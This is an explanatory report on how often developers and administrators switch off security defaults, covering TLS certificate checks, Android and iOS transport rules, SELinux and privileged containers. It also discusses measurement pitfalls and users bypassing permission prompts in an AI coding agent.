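# How often developers switch off security defaults, and what that predicts for AI safeguards

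## What counts as switching off a security default, and how is the rate measured?

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen one. Many software defaults block or check something risky. Developers, administrators and ordinary users change these settings, often because the protection has stopped something they were trying to do. Published rates range from about 1% to over two thirds, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count. AI coding agents also ship with protections that users can turn off, and companies that sell access to AI models let developers loosen some of the filters on harmful content.

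In *how we can disable the SSL verification in the python implementation/code*, a post on the London Stock Exchange Group's developer forum, a developer asks how to turn off a certificate check. Their Python program was supposed to fetch data from Refinitiv, a financial data service, but it could not log in because of the error "self-signed certificate in certificate chain". In programs that use requests, a popular Python library for contacting web servers, adding `verify=False` turns the check off, so the error goes away and the data arrives. The library checks certificates by default, according to *Request without certificate validation*, a documentation page for CodeQL, a tool that scans code for security flaws. The same page gives a safer fix, which is to tell the library where to find the certificate it should trust, so that the check passes and stays on.

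### The protections in plain terms

The check in the forum case is part of TLS, the encryption used for web addresses that begin with https. Encryption hides a conversation from outsiders but does not establish who is at the other end, so the server also presents a certificate, a digital document used to prove its identity. The program checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate, and that the certificate carries the name of the server the program meant to reach. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, explained in *disabling cert checks* (2025) that if a program skips this check, nothing prevents a third party from posing as the server or sitting between it and the program. That party can then read passwords and alter data on the way. A self-signed certificate is one that no outside authority has signed. An attacker might well present one, but so do many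 company networks that inspect their own staff's traffic, and the developer cannot tell from the error message which has happened.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Refinitiv's data service has one, and so do large AI models. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model sends each message through that model's API. A developer sets the API's options once, in code, and they apply to everyone who uses the finished product. In an AI API, these options can include a safety setting that controls how strictly the system filters harmful content.

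SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) adds a second layer of access rules to Linux, the operating system on most servers. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gives the example of a web server in *Getting started with SELinux*. The rules let the web server open the website's files but not the database's, so an intruder who takes it over still cannot use it to read the database's files. SELinux has three modes. Enforcing mode, the default, blocks whatever the rules do not allow. Permissive mode allows violations but logs them, and disabled mode neither blocks nor logs them.

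Content Security Policy is a list of rules a website sends to a visitor's browser about which scripts and other material a page may load. As web.dev's *Content security policy* explains, a browser without these rules treats all code on a page as the site's own, including code an attacker has planted. The protection starts only when the site's developers write and send a policy. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, describes the policy as a tool for web developers.

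Telemetry is data that a program sends to its maker about how people use it, such as which features they open and when it crashes.

### Off, never on, and refused

"They had it turned off" can mean that someone removed a protective default, as in the forum case. In every such case somebody made a change, even if they only pasted in a line from elsewhere. The opt-out rate is the share of those covered by a default who switch it off.

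An opt-in protection is off until someone turns it on, so it can be absent without anyone deciding against it. Content Security Policy is one example. Certificate checking in Python was another, because for years Python's built-in tools for contacting web servers encrypted connections without checking certificates by default. According to Red Hat's *Certificate verification in Python standard library HTTP clients*, many application developers did not know this or assumed that the checks took place. Python's developers made checking the default from versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3 (Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg, 2015, *PEP 493*). An unchecked connection in an older version may therefore not reflect anyone's decision, while in a newer version it means that someone disabled the check. Red Hat also added the check to an older version of Python but left it off until an administrator enabled it. Anyone counting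 Python programs that skip the check needs to know which version of Python each one runs on and who supplied that version.

Curl's users argued over this distinction in August 2002, when curl did not yet check certificates by default. One of them, Cris Bailiff, wanted the check on by default because users "almost never choose to specifically enable" security measures. Stenberg (2002), in *those SSL certificates*, quoted the remark and wrote that he was slowly being convinced. Curl has checked certificates by default since that October. If Bailiff was right, we should expect a high share of sites or programs to lack an opt-in protection, and we can infer little from that share about how many people would remove the same protection if it were on by default.

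A single study can measure both disabled defaults and missing optional protections. *Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Android apps by intercepting their traffic in a laboratory with three kinds of certificate: one from an authority that the phone did not trust, a valid one for the wrong name, and one from an authority that the researchers had added to the phone's trusted list. An app that accepts either of the first two is missing a check that Android expects it to make. Accepting the third just means that the app does not use pinning, an extra measure that limits an app to one particular certificate, so its developers may never have switched anything off.

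Telemetry is a data-collection default, and people who turn it off gain some privacy without losing any protection. Opt-out rates are good evidence of how often people keep the settings they are given, but counting opt-outs as disabled protections would group privacy-minded users with careless ones.

A protective default can be switched off to different degrees. A blanket switch removes a protection everywhere. For example, Coghlan and colleagues proposed an environment variable, a setting outside the program's code, that makes a whole Python process stop checking certificates. A scoped exception loosens the protection for only one domain, command, session or debug build. Examples include `verify=False` on a single request and SELinux's option to put only the web server into permissive mode while the rest of the system keeps enforcing. Some switches also have a gate, a check by someone else,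 such as an app store or an employer, that a developer must pass before loosening the protection. If a study records every loosening as "off", a blanket switch on a bank's server gets the same weight as an exception in one test script.

Developers sometimes weaken a security default without using an off switch. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) reviews studies in which developers wrote their own ineffective certificate checks. Some of these checks accept any server name, others look only at the expiry date, and others note an error but let the program continue. Because the checks still run, a search for the usual off switch would miss them.

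It can also be unclear who switched a default off. Stenberg (2017), in *curl-users--insecure*, suspected that many people paste `-k`, the curl option that disables certificate checks, into their commands without knowing what it means, and that many others unknowingly run scripts containing it. A scan of the scripts would count all of these people as unprotected, but a survey asking whether they had ever disabled certificate checks would miss most of them.

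### Four measures and one invented example

Suppose that 1,000 software projects use a library that checks certificates by default. Today, 940 of them have no code that sets the check. The other 60 set it explicitly, 54 to turn it off and six to make it stricter. Of the 940, 246 once had a line that turned the check off, mostly for an afternoon of testing, and later removed it. The 54 projects with the check off are mainly small internal tools, and together they make 10,000 of the million connections that all the projects make in a day.

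| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate over the exposed population (everyone to whom the default applies, including those who never touched it) | 54 of 1,000 projects | 5.4% |
| Rate among customisers (only those who changed the setting at all) | 54 of 60 projects | 90% |
| Share that have ever switched off | 54 + 246 = 300 of 1,000 projects | 30% |
| Share of traffic without protection | 10,000 of 1,000,000 connections | 1% |

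All four figures in the table are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline. The 5.4% is the share of all projects that are open to interception today. The 90% is the share that turned the check off among projects that touched the setting, and it would be the same if only ten projects in a million had touched it and nine of those had turned the check off. It is also the easiest of the four to misread, because it excludes the 940 projects that left the setting alone.

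The 30% is the share of teams that have disabled the check at some point, even briefly. Each of them then had to remember to restore it, and some teams forget. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) cites a study by Fahl and colleagues in which developers had disabled TLS features for testing and forgotten to restore them for the released product. The 1% depends almost entirely on which projects are unprotected. If one of the 54 were a popular phone app, the figure might jump to half of all connections without any change in the other three measures.

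Anthropic has published several such figures for Claude Code, its AI agent that writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. The agent asks for permission before it takes a risky action, except in bypass mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes anyone who has ever done either, and it combines turning off all prompts with what may be a much narrower exception. The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who open many sessions count for more. Neither figure is the share of users who currently work in bypass mode, which is what a rate over the exposed population would give.

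### Where the figures come from

Six kinds of data supply nearly all the published rates, and each has a typical bias.

- Scans of published apps miss some code and misjudge some of the rest. Tools that read an app's code without running it are error-prone, and tools that run the app see only the parts they manage to reach. Yang and colleagues used AI agents to tap through apps as a person would, and found 22.42% of 37,349 open to interception.
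- Searches of public code usually produce a count with nothing to divide it by. In February 2025 Stenberg searched GitHub, the largest host of public code, for one spelling of the instruction that turns off curl's certificate check and got some 140,000 matching repositories; a second spelling added 153,000 matches. Some of these lines run only under certain conditions, and some of the programs may use pinning instead. Other spellings, and all private code, escape the search.
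- Machine reports, in which computers send their settings to a vendor or a monitoring service, cover only machines whose owners allow it. They also catch a moment: on Red Hat's systems a switch to permissive mode with the `setenforce` command lasts only until the next restart.
- Company usage data covers real behaviour on a large scale, but the company chooses which figures to publish and how to define them. Anthropic released the figures above in an announcement that argued for replacing permission prompts with an automated check.
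- Surveys reach people who like answering surveys. Curl collects no telemetry, so its developers have to ask, and Stenberg (2025) had 1,140 answers to speak for a tool in billions of installations. Stenberg says openly that self-selected respondents make the results hard to interpret.
- Experiments put people in an artificial setting. Anthropic's study of how well people catch dangerous commands used 1,053 paid testers who worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them. They had no code of their own to lose, which could make them careless, though being watched could have had the opposite effect.

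Page views are sometimes used as a weaker substitute for a measured rate. GitHub user owtaylor reported in *CURL_CA_BUNDLE= disables certificate verification* that giving one setting an empty value switched off certificate checks in every program that used the requests library. The library's maintainers treated this as a bug and fixed it, and they also refused to add an official blanket switch. Some users objected that companies relied on the trick, and one cited as evidence a Stack Overflow page about it with some 29,000 views. A maintainer replied that people open many such pages only because a search engine suggested them. That objection is sound, but the number of people who used the trick is still unknown and may have been large.

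None of these rates measures harm. An unchecked connection causes a loss only if someone in a position to intercept it does so; Yang and colleagues attacked apps on their own devices and took no real user's data. Switching off a check is also sometimes sensible. Daniel.haxx.se (2020) mentions a user who does not yet have the right certificate to check against, and a misconfigured server that someone needs to query quickly. A protection can also be on without working. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, a possible sign of approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them after seeing many. All four measures would count a developer who approves everything in this way as protected.

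## How often do app developers turn off certificate checks and encryption?

Phone apps are a convenient place to count switched-off protections because anyone can download an app and inspect it. In 2012 Sascha Fahl and colleagues analysed 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 8% were open to interception because their code mishandled certificates. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman, Fahl and colleagues, 2021) examined the same question in a far larger collection of apps.

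Android checked certificates correctly by default in 2012. To change the check, for instance to make an app accept a test server's self-signed certificate, a developer had to write a trust manager, the code that decides whether to accept a certificate. The shortest trust manager to write is an empty one, which accepts every certificate. According to Oltrogge and colleagues, 95% of the 2012 apps with custom certificate code had switched the check off. The 8% is a share of all the apps scanned, not only those with custom code.

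Later scans have put the share of Android apps with a broken certificate check between 3% and 37%, and much of the difference comes from the method. Sounthiraraj and colleagues (2014) searched the code of 23,418 apps, flagged 1,453 as suspicious, and confirmed the flaw in 726 (3.1% of the total) by running the apps. Oltrogge and colleagues analyzed only the code. They ran CryptoGuard, a scanner released in 2019, on 15,000 randomly chosen apps and found 5,511 (36.7%) with a faulty trust manager or a faulty check of the server's name.

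CryptoGuard does not test whether the code it flags ever runs, so it counts a faulty routine that no connection uses the same as one that protects the login page. It also cannot separate the developer's own code from library code. The rise from 8% to 36.7% does not show that developers grew more careless after 2012, because Oltrogge and colleagues used a different tool and a random sample instead of popular apps.

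The live test by Yang and colleagues found that 22.42% of apps were open to interception. It counted only connections that the researchers managed to break into, so dormant code doesn't inflate the figure. The figure is probably an undercount, because on 100 apps that a researcher had also tested by hand, the tool in its best configuration found about 90% of the vulnerable ones. The median vulnerability had lasted more than 1,300 days. The team traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries, the ready-made packages that developers add to an app for advertising, analytics and similar jobs. The share of developers who decided to switch the check off must therefore be smaller than the share of vulnerable apps, since many developers only added a library that had already done it.

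### Android's block on unencrypted traffic

Google responded to the early findings by making custom certificate code unnecessary. Android 7, released in August 2016, introduced the Network Security Configuration, a settings file where developers can set which certificates an app trusts and whether it may use unencrypted HTTP. Android 7 also stopped apps from trusting certificates that the phone's user had installed. Android 9, released in August 2018, blocked HTTP by default.

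These defaults depend on the app's target, which is the Android version its developer declares it was built for. An app that targets Android 8 may use HTTP even on a newer phone. Google Play therefore began requiring new apps to target Android 9 or higher in August 2019, and applied the same rule to updates from November 2019. An app that nobody updates keeps the older, looser default.

A developer can lift the block on HTTP for the whole app with one line in the configuration file, or only for named domains with a longer entry. An older switch in the manifest, the file that describes an app to the phone, also lifts the block for the whole app, but Android ignores it if the app has a configuration file.

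Oltrogge and colleagues collected 1,335,322 free apps that had been updated since August 2016. Of these, 99,212 had their own configuration file, and 88,174 of those files (88.87%) made the app less secure than the default would have. That percentage, the paper's best-known figure, covers only those 99,212 apps. The same 88,174 apps make up 6.6% of the whole collection. The opt-out rate for the block on HTTP has to be calculated from the 565,910 apps that targeted Android 9 or higher, because the block did not apply to the rest.

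| How the app re-allowed HTTP | Apps | Share of the 565,910 apps under the block |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, in the manifest | 174,369 | 30.8% |
| Everywhere, in the configuration file | 57,123 | 10.1% |
| Only for named domains, in the configuration file | 26,937 | 4.8% |
| Total, if no app appears twice | 258,429 | 45.7% |

The total could be slightly too high because some apps may be counted twice. In the whole collection, 18,764 apps had both a configuration file and the manifest switch. If the table counted all of them twice, the corrected rate would be 42%. Either way, more than 40% of the apps under the new default had opted out within two years of its release. About nine in ten of the apps that opted out used a blanket switch.

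The paper's text gives only the 14.85% that opted out through the configuration file. That figure omits the two thirds of opt-outs made through the older manifest switch.

Developers overrode another default from the same period much less often. Only 8,606 apps went back to trusting certificates installed by the phone's user, which is 0.78% of the 1,098,479 apps the default covers (those targeting Android 7 or higher). The paper prints 8.67% next to that total, but that is the share of the 99,212 apps with configuration files.

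The two defaults share a settings file, and the apps overlap heavily, yet developers turn off the block on HTTP almost sixty times as often as the block on user-installed certificates. The likeliest reason is that the HTTP block gets in the way more often, because it cuts finished apps off from any server that does not offer encryption. Developers mostly need user-installed certificates while testing, when they inspect their own app's encrypted traffic, and Android has a testing exception that released apps ignore. The researchers found that exception in 10,085 apps, more than the number that had loosened the rule for everyone.

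### What the opted-out apps actually sent

An app that re-allows HTTP may never use it. If all its servers offer encryption, the block would matter only if one of them stopped. Some exceptions are also harmless. The addresses developers exempted most often were 127.0.0.1 and localhost, which both mean the phone itself, so the traffic never crosses a network.

Oltrogge and colleagues installed 20 random apps that had re-allowed HTTP and monitored their traffic. Thirteen sent user data unencrypted. Most of it was advertising, tracking and debugging information, including device identifiers, but a smart-home app and a school app also sent usernames and passwords. The researchers also tested 20 apps that seemed likely to handle sensitive data. Eleven used HTTP, and all eleven sent login details that way. This second group isn't representative of apps in general, because the researchers found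 it by searching for web addresses containing words like "login". If the rate of 13 in 20 from the random sample held for all apps that re-allowed HTTP, around 30% of the apps under the default would be sending some user data unencrypted, though a sample of 20 leaves a very wide margin of error.

*Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) found that, across 18,446 apps, an average of 72.5% of the addresses the apps contact used HTTPS, with no clear improvement as apps matured.

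Oltrogge and colleagues also checked whether the exceptions were necessary. They found that in 8,935 apps, at least one server on the exception list offered a valid encrypted connection, so the developer didn't need to exempt it. The lists included google.com and facebook.com. The paper calls such downgrades "usually unnecessary", but this count doesn't support "usually", because it covers only about a quarter of the roughly 35,000 apps that had exceptions for named domains.

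The block on HTTP traffic can also fail in apps that never opted out, because Android leaves it to each networking library to enforce the setting. *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020) tested ten popular libraries, and three sent HTTP traffic even when the app's settings prohibited it.

### A second crawl, and Google's own count

Possemato and Fratantonio studied a different set of 125,419 apps, from among the most-installed on Google Play. When they first downloaded the apps, in June and July 2019, only 16,332 had set a network policy, either in the manifest or in a configuration file. Of those, 84.8% allowed HTTP. The paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 97%, but the detailed results show that this covers only the apps that used the manifest.

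The researchers repeated the download between April and June 2020, after Google Play began requiring updates to target Android 9, and obtained 108,542 of the same apps. By then 65,722 targeted Android 9 or higher, and 35,789 blocked HTTP throughout. If the new default covered all the blocking apps, 45.5% of the apps it covered had opted out. The paper does not include this rate, but it is almost identical to the 45.7% from the larger collection.

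In the same crawl, 72,753 apps allowed HTTP, but 42,353 of them did so only because they still targeted an older version of Android, where the protection was never on. Counting every app that allows HTTP as an opt-out would give a rate of 67%, which is more than twenty points too high.

*An Update on Android TLS Adoption* (Bonné and Brubaker, 2019), a post on Google's developer blog, reported much higher rates of blocking than the academic studies. It found that 80% of Android apps blocked unencrypted traffic by default, as did 90% of those targeting Android 9 or higher. The post did not define its sample or what counted as blocking. Google may have reached 90% by counting an app as opted out only if its configuration file lifts the block everywhere. Such apps make up 10.1% of the exposed population in Oltrogge and colleagues' data, which would leave about 90% blocking, though the match may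 be a coincidence. The 80% is harder to explain, since Possemato and Fratantonio found only 33% of apps blocking HTTP half a year later. Perhaps Google looked only at recently updated apps. Until Google publishes its method, the academic figures are the better guide, because they give a separate count for each switch.

No scan of comparable size covers the years since 2020, and the rate may have fallen as servers moved to encryption. Some developers still use these switches. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found configuration files that re-enabled HTTP in three health apps, including one that allowed it for its own server.

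Google plans to retire the manifest switch in a future Android release, according to *Behavior changes*, its documentation for Android 17. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android 17 Beta Introduces Secure-By-Default Architecture* reported that apps built for Android 17 would already need a configuration file as well as the switch to use HTTP, but Google's documentation doesn't mention this requirement. Once the switch is gone, developers can still allow HTTP everywhere with one line in the configuration file, so many may replace one blanket switch with another.

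### Copied settings and advertising libraries

Bonné and Brubaker wrote that any unencrypted connection from an app under the new default "is the result of an explicit choice by the developer". Possemato and Fratantonio studied why apps had weak settings and found that many developers had made this choice by copying someone else's settings.

The researchers sorted the 8,727 configuration files from their 2019 download into groups with identical contents, ignoring the order of the settings. All but 1,543 matched at least one other file. In the largest group, which covered 1,595 apps, the files did nothing except allow HTTP everywhere. Identical short files are weak evidence of copying, since there are few ways to write one line. Unusual details are stronger evidence. Dozens of apps had rules for example.com, a placeholder address from the documentation, and some tried to pin a certificate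 whose fingerprint was the letter B repeated 44 times. The researchers traced these files to Android's own developer site and to Stack Overflow.

Oltrogge and colleagues found another copied file in 1,609 apps. It came from the instructions of MoPub, an advertising company then owned by Twitter, and it allows unencrypted HTTP connections to every site except example.com. The developers had pasted it in unchanged, so their apps blocked those connections only to a site they had no reason to contact.

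Possemato and Fratantonio reviewed the instructions of 29 widely used advertising libraries and found eleven that told developers to allow HTTP for the whole app. None of the eleven explained the risk, and one justified the change by saying that Android 9 required it. Two also suggested trusting certificates installed by the phone's user, although neither library needed them.

Advertising companies had a reason to ask developers to allow unencrypted traffic. Each time an app has an ad slot to fill, an advertising network auctions it, and the winning ad may sit on a server that does not offer encryption. The advertising library cannot list these servers in advance, and the configuration file only accepts exceptions by domain, so a developer who wants every ad to load must allow unencrypted traffic for the whole app. Possemato and Fratantonio proposed a format that would let a developer make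 an exception for the advertising library alone.

The researchers also measured how much MoPub needed the exception in one app, Hunter Assassin, a game with more than 50 million installations. They played it ten times for ten minutes and recorded which part of the app opened each connection. MoPub's library contacted 83 domains, all but one over encrypted connections. The unencrypted connection fetched an image from MoPub's own server. This was only one game, and a different ad auction might have produced more unencrypted ads, but here the app gave up its protection for one image that MoPub could have served securely.

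Most apps that allowed HTTP had no detected advertising library whose instructions called for it. In the 2020 download, 75.6% of the apps that contained one of the eleven libraries allowed HTTP, compared with 66.1% of the others. If the libraries caused the whole gap, they would account for about 900 of the 72,753 apps that allowed HTTP. The researchers suspected that their detection tool missed many libraries, so the true number is probably larger.

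### What Google Play let through

Between May 2016 and March 2017, Google also announced that Google Play would block three kinds of unsafe certificate code: trust managers that accept invalid certificates, hostname checks that accept the wrong name, and embedded browser windows that continue after a certificate error.

Oltrogge and colleagues tested Google Play's screening by posing as a developer who had accidentally left such code in an app. They submitted 18 variants, and Google Play accepted 16. It accepted an empty trust manager, even one named TrustAllTrustManager, the most common name for such code in the 2012 study. It also accepted a hostname check that approved every name. It rejected an embedded browser that ignored all certificate errors, but accepted the same flaw once the researchers had put it behind a debugging option. The only other variant it rejected contained an old version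 of ACRA, a crash-reporting library. The team withdrew each accepted app at once, and nobody installed any of them.

We can't estimate what proportion of real apps Google Play rejects from eighteen deliberate submissions. But the results help explain why the scan of 15,000 apps found so much faulty code three years after the announcements, and why Yang and colleagues could still intercept traffic from 2025 versions of popular apps. Google may have tightened the checks since the experiment.

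Lifting the block on HTTP did not count as a violation. According to Bonné and Brubaker, Google Play's pre-launch report warned developers who allowed unencrypted traffic for all domains, but they could still publish their apps. The 45.7% rate is therefore for a setting that developers could change with one line, risking at most a warning.

### App Transport Security on the iPhone

Apple introduced a similar default, App Transport Security (ATS), with iOS 9 in 2015, three years before Google did. ATS is stricter than Android's block. Apple's *Preventing Insecure Network Connections* explains that a server must present a valid certificate and support both TLS 1.2 or later and forward secrecy, which keeps recorded traffic unreadable even if someone later steals the server's key. A server can therefore use encryption and still fail to meet these requirements. ATS does not cover connections that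 an app makes through the system's lower-level networking tools.

Developers can switch ATS off for a whole app with one setting, `NSAllowsArbitraryLoads`. They can also exempt individual domains, and Apple later added exceptions for streamed media and for web pages shown inside an app.

In June 2016 Apple announced that apps submitted to the App Store would have to support ATS by the end of the year. It postponed the deadline just before Christmas and later dropped the requirement. NowSecure's *New Year's resolution for iOS developers* (2017) reported that 80% of the top 50 free iOS apps had ATS switched off in August 2016, as did 80% of 201 popular free apps in January 2017.

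The largest count for iOS dates from 2019, when the mobile security company Wandera analysed 30,000 apps commonly used by employees. Dark Reading's *Study Finds Most Popular iOS Apps Are Not Encrypting Data* reports that 67.8% had App Transport Security (ATS) switched off globally and used none of its finer settings, while 5.3% used the newer scoped exceptions. The headline overstates the finding, because an app with ATS off can still encrypt everything it sends. Wandera acknowledged this, according to Help Net Security's *Two-thirds of iOS apps don't use App Transport Security*.

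Help Net Security also reported that ATS was on in 45.9% of the paid apps and 26.2% of the free ones. Paid apps usually carry no advertising, and both MoPub and Google's AdMob network were recommending at the time that developers disable ATS entirely so that ads would load. The difference fits the advertising explanation, though paid apps differ from free ones in other ways too. Some developers seem to have been confused by the settings, since 9.2% of all the apps switched ATS off everywhere and also listed individual domains to exempt, which is redundant.

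The 67.8% is not directly comparable with the 41% of Android apps that used a blanket switch, because ATS rejects more servers and Wandera chose its apps by how much employees use them. The difference therefore doesn't show that iPhone developers are less careful. Apple asks developers to justify a global exception when they submit an app, but Wandera found that a weak justification was usually enough.

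Wandera's figure is also seven years old, and the advice to developers has changed. Google's *App Transport Security*, a help page for developers who show Google's ads, was last updated in August 2025 and recommends exceptions only for media and web content. Developers who follow it would keep ATS on for the rest of the app, so the share using the blanket switch today could be well below two thirds.

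### Why a count of curl matches is not a rate

Stenberg ran two GitHub searches for lines that turn off curl's certificate check. Repeated a year later, the second search returned 181,000 matches, up about 18% from 153,000.

The increase does not show that developers were disabling the check more often. GitHub hosts more code every year, and if the number of projects that use curl grew by more than 18%, the share with the check turned off fell. Calculating that share would require counting all the public projects that use curl. It would also require removing duplicates, because every project that copies a library containing the line into its own repository adds another match.

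The searches do show that developers still turn off certificate checks after more than twenty years of checking by default. In a post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes looking through some of the matches and finding many genuine cases, most of them sloppy. Researchers blamed curl's interface for such mistakes in 2012, but Stenberg rejects that charge. The post also lists security flaws published in 2024 that were caused by disabled certificate checks. In one, Nest smart-home devices made some of their requests without checking certificates. Another affected Collabora Online, an office suite.

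Some of the matches will have better reasons behind them. One commenter on the post worked on a device that had to contact servers inside customers' own networks. The device had no list of trusted authorities and no way to load one, and the servers' certificates listed their public addresses. Neither the certificate's issuer nor the server's name could pass the checks, so the company routinely turned both checks off. It has since added a way to upload a trusted certificate and check the server's name, but customers will have to turn that on themselves.

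## How often do administrators disable SELinux and container confinement?

Certificate checks and Android's block on HTTP protect data traveling between machines. SELinux and containers limit what a program can do to the machine it runs on, so an intruder who takes over one program does not gain control of everything else. The people who switch off these limits are mostly administrators, who tend to notice them when a service stops working.

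### What a denial looks like

SELinux puts a label on every process and every file. A policy, which usually comes with the Linux distribution, lists what processes with one label may do to files with another. In enforcing mode the kernel, the core of the operating system, applies the policy even to programs running as root, the administrator account. Permissive mode only logs violations. In disabled mode the kernel loads no policy, and new files get no labels. The system may no longer work if an administrator later turns SELinux back on, so *SELinux*, an online guide, advises against using disabled mode at all.

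*The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow* (Horky, 2025) describes an SELinux denial that Red Hat caused in its own software in February 2024. The company's Insights client, which sends data about customers' machines to Red Hat, uses the encryption tool gpg to check signatures. Horky, a Red Hat engineer, changed the client so that gpg would work in a temporary directory instead of root's home directory. The new directory carried the client's label, and the SELinux policy did not let gpg write to directories with that label. The client crashed, and because its service was not set to restart after a failure, the affected machines stopped reporting and updating the client. Horky's team did not learn of the problem for a week.

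An administrator who looked at such a machine would have seen a failed service. The explanation was in a separate audit log, in a line containing `avc: denied { write }` and the two labels. The quickest way to get past a denial is to type `setenforce 0`, which puts every program on the machine into permissive mode. Horky eventually fixed the problem by creating the directory where gpg had permission to write.

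### What Fedora's voluntary reports recorded

Many Linux users believe that hardly anyone leaves SELinux enabled. In 2009 Lennart Poettering, a developer on Fedora, the community distribution that Red Hat sponsors, called SELinux "one of the first features most people disable". James Morris, a kernel developer, replied "False" and cited figures from Smolt, a program that let users send Fedora a description of their hardware and a few settings (Morris 2009, *What I HATE about F11*). The Smolt data appear to be the only large public measurement of SELinux use.

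In February 2008, Smolt's public page listed SELinux as enabled on 46.7% of 347,347 machines. Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, immediately questioned the figure. Walsh (2008), who worked on SELinux at Red Hat, explained in the same thread that Smolt recorded SELinux as disabled whenever it had no data for a machine. Fedora 8, then about three months old, was the first release to report the setting properly. Morris asked for a query limited to Fedora 8 and reported that 94% of those machines had SELinux enabled.

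The 94% figure is much better, though the database behind it had other faults. If 94% of the 130,282 Fedora 8 machines had SELinux enabled, they account for about 122,000 of the 162,262 machines that the public page listed as enabled. Test versions could add at most another 6,437. More than 30,000 others must then have been running releases that were not supposed to report the setting. Smalley (2008), of the US National Security Agency, where SELinux originated, called the public page "essentially useless in its current form".

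Later figures fell between these two. Anderson (2008), in *SElinux on upgraded machines*, copied the page in December 2008, when it covered 175,385 machines and showed SELinux enabled on 85.5% of them. In July 2010 a developer wrote "Nobody I know enables SELinux", and Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied with Smolt's then-current figure of 68.9%. Gaudreault (2010) added that Smolt listed another 18.7% as "Unknown". Excluding those machines, the 2010 figure is almost the same as the one from December 2008.

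| Smolt figure | SELinux enabled | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008, public page | 46.7% | All, with missing data recorded as disabled |
| February 2008, special query | 94% | Fedora 8 only |
| December 2008, public page | 85.5% | 175,385 machines |
| July 2010, public page | 68.9% | All, including 18.7% unknown |
| July 2010, without the unknowns | 84.7% | Machines with a known setting |

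SELinux can be enabled without enforcing its policy, as it is in permissive mode. A separate breakdown on the December 2008 page showed 75.7% of machines enforcing, 3.1% permissive, 9.9% with SELinux disabled and 3.1% without it installed. The remaining 8.2% were listed as "targeted", a policy name that doesn't indicate the mode. If all of those machines were enforcing, the enforcing share was 83.9%, so between 16% and 24% of the reporting machines lacked SELinux enforcement. The opt-out rate was probably a little lower, because Smolt also received reports from distributions without real SELinux support, whose users had nothing to switch off.

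### Who sent the reports

Fedora asked users to join Smolt when they first started a new installation, and those who agreed sent a report about once a month. Nemoy (2008), who worked on Smolt, estimated that it covered about 10% of Fedora use. Farris (2008) conceded to another user in *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?* that it also missed most automated installations. Companies often set up servers that way, and few Smolt reports listed the machine as a server, so the figures mainly describe people who run Fedora on a desktop or laptop.

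The timing of the reports probably inflated the share with SELinux on, because new users sent their first report before SELinux had much chance to cause problems. Morris acknowledged in 2009 that the figures jumped with each new Fedora release and then fell as the monthly reports came in, though a clear majority still had SELinux enabled. The decline is consistent with some people switching SELinux off after a few weeks, which may also explain part of the gap between the 94% for a three-month-old release and the later figures of around 85%.

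It is harder to say how participants differed from other users. People who agree to send data may also be more likely to keep default settings, which would make the true opt-out rate higher. Or they may be enthusiasts who change settings more readily, which would make it lower. Morris thought either was possible. According to the Fedora Project's *Smolt retirement*, Fedora decided to retire Smolt in 2012 partly because voluntary reports could not support conclusions about all Fedora installations.

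Even so, Smolt's sample would have to be very biased for most people to have disabled SELinux. If Smolt covered a tenth of Fedora machines and 85% of those had SELinux enabled, about 54% of the rest would need to have it disabled to make a bare majority overall. Developers who believed that most people disable it were probably generalising from colleagues, who run unusual software and change more settings than most people do.

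### Nothing reliable since 2010

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how often administrators disable SELinux since then. In 2012 someone on the mailing list of CentOS, a free distribution built from Red Hat's code, asked for production statistics. Peltier (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, answered only from personal experience at a research institution, where SELinux was enforcing on almost all the servers and off on all the desktops. If that pattern is common, Smolt's desktop figures understate how often servers were enforcing.

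Other administrators may never have chosen their SELinux setting. According to Ctrl.blog's *Linode and Vultr no longer disables SELinux in Fedora Server*, two hosting companies used to supply Fedora servers with SELinux turned off. When they changed this, existing servers kept the old setting. A scan of their customers' servers would have found many without SELinux, even though very few customers had disabled it themselves.

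Counting the automation scripts that disable SELinux would help estimate how often administrators do it, because they use tools such as Ansible to apply the same settings to many servers, and one line in a script can switch SELinux off on all of them. *GLITCH* (2022) scanned automation scripts and found at least one of eight security weaknesses in 19.6% of the Ansible scripts. Hard-coded passwords and unnecessary administrator rights were among the most common. Disabling SELinux is not one of the eight, so the 19.6% figure does not show how often administrators disable it.

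Red Hat could probably calculate how often its customers disable SELinux, since Insights collects data from their machines. But the 2024 outage affected only machines with SELinux enabled, so counting the machines still reporting that month would have overstated the share with SELinux off. When Horky's colleagues asked how many systems the outage had affected, they did not know how to find out.

### Privileged containers

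Many administrators now run their services in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs, although all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Kubernetes is the most widely used system for running containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Developers describe what Kubernetes should run in manifests, text files that can include security settings for each container.

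Linux divides the powers of root into units called capabilities, such as the ability to send forged network packets. A container normally gets a limited set of capabilities and no access to the host machine's devices. The line `privileged: true` in a manifest gives a container every capability and access to the devices, and exempts it from SELinux's rules. Shamim, Hu and Rahman (2025), in *On Prescription or Off Prescription?*, quote an expert who called this setting "the most dangerous flag in the history of computing". An intruder in a privileged container can usually take over the host. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KubeCap*, cite two studies in which one such container was enough to compromise a whole cluster.

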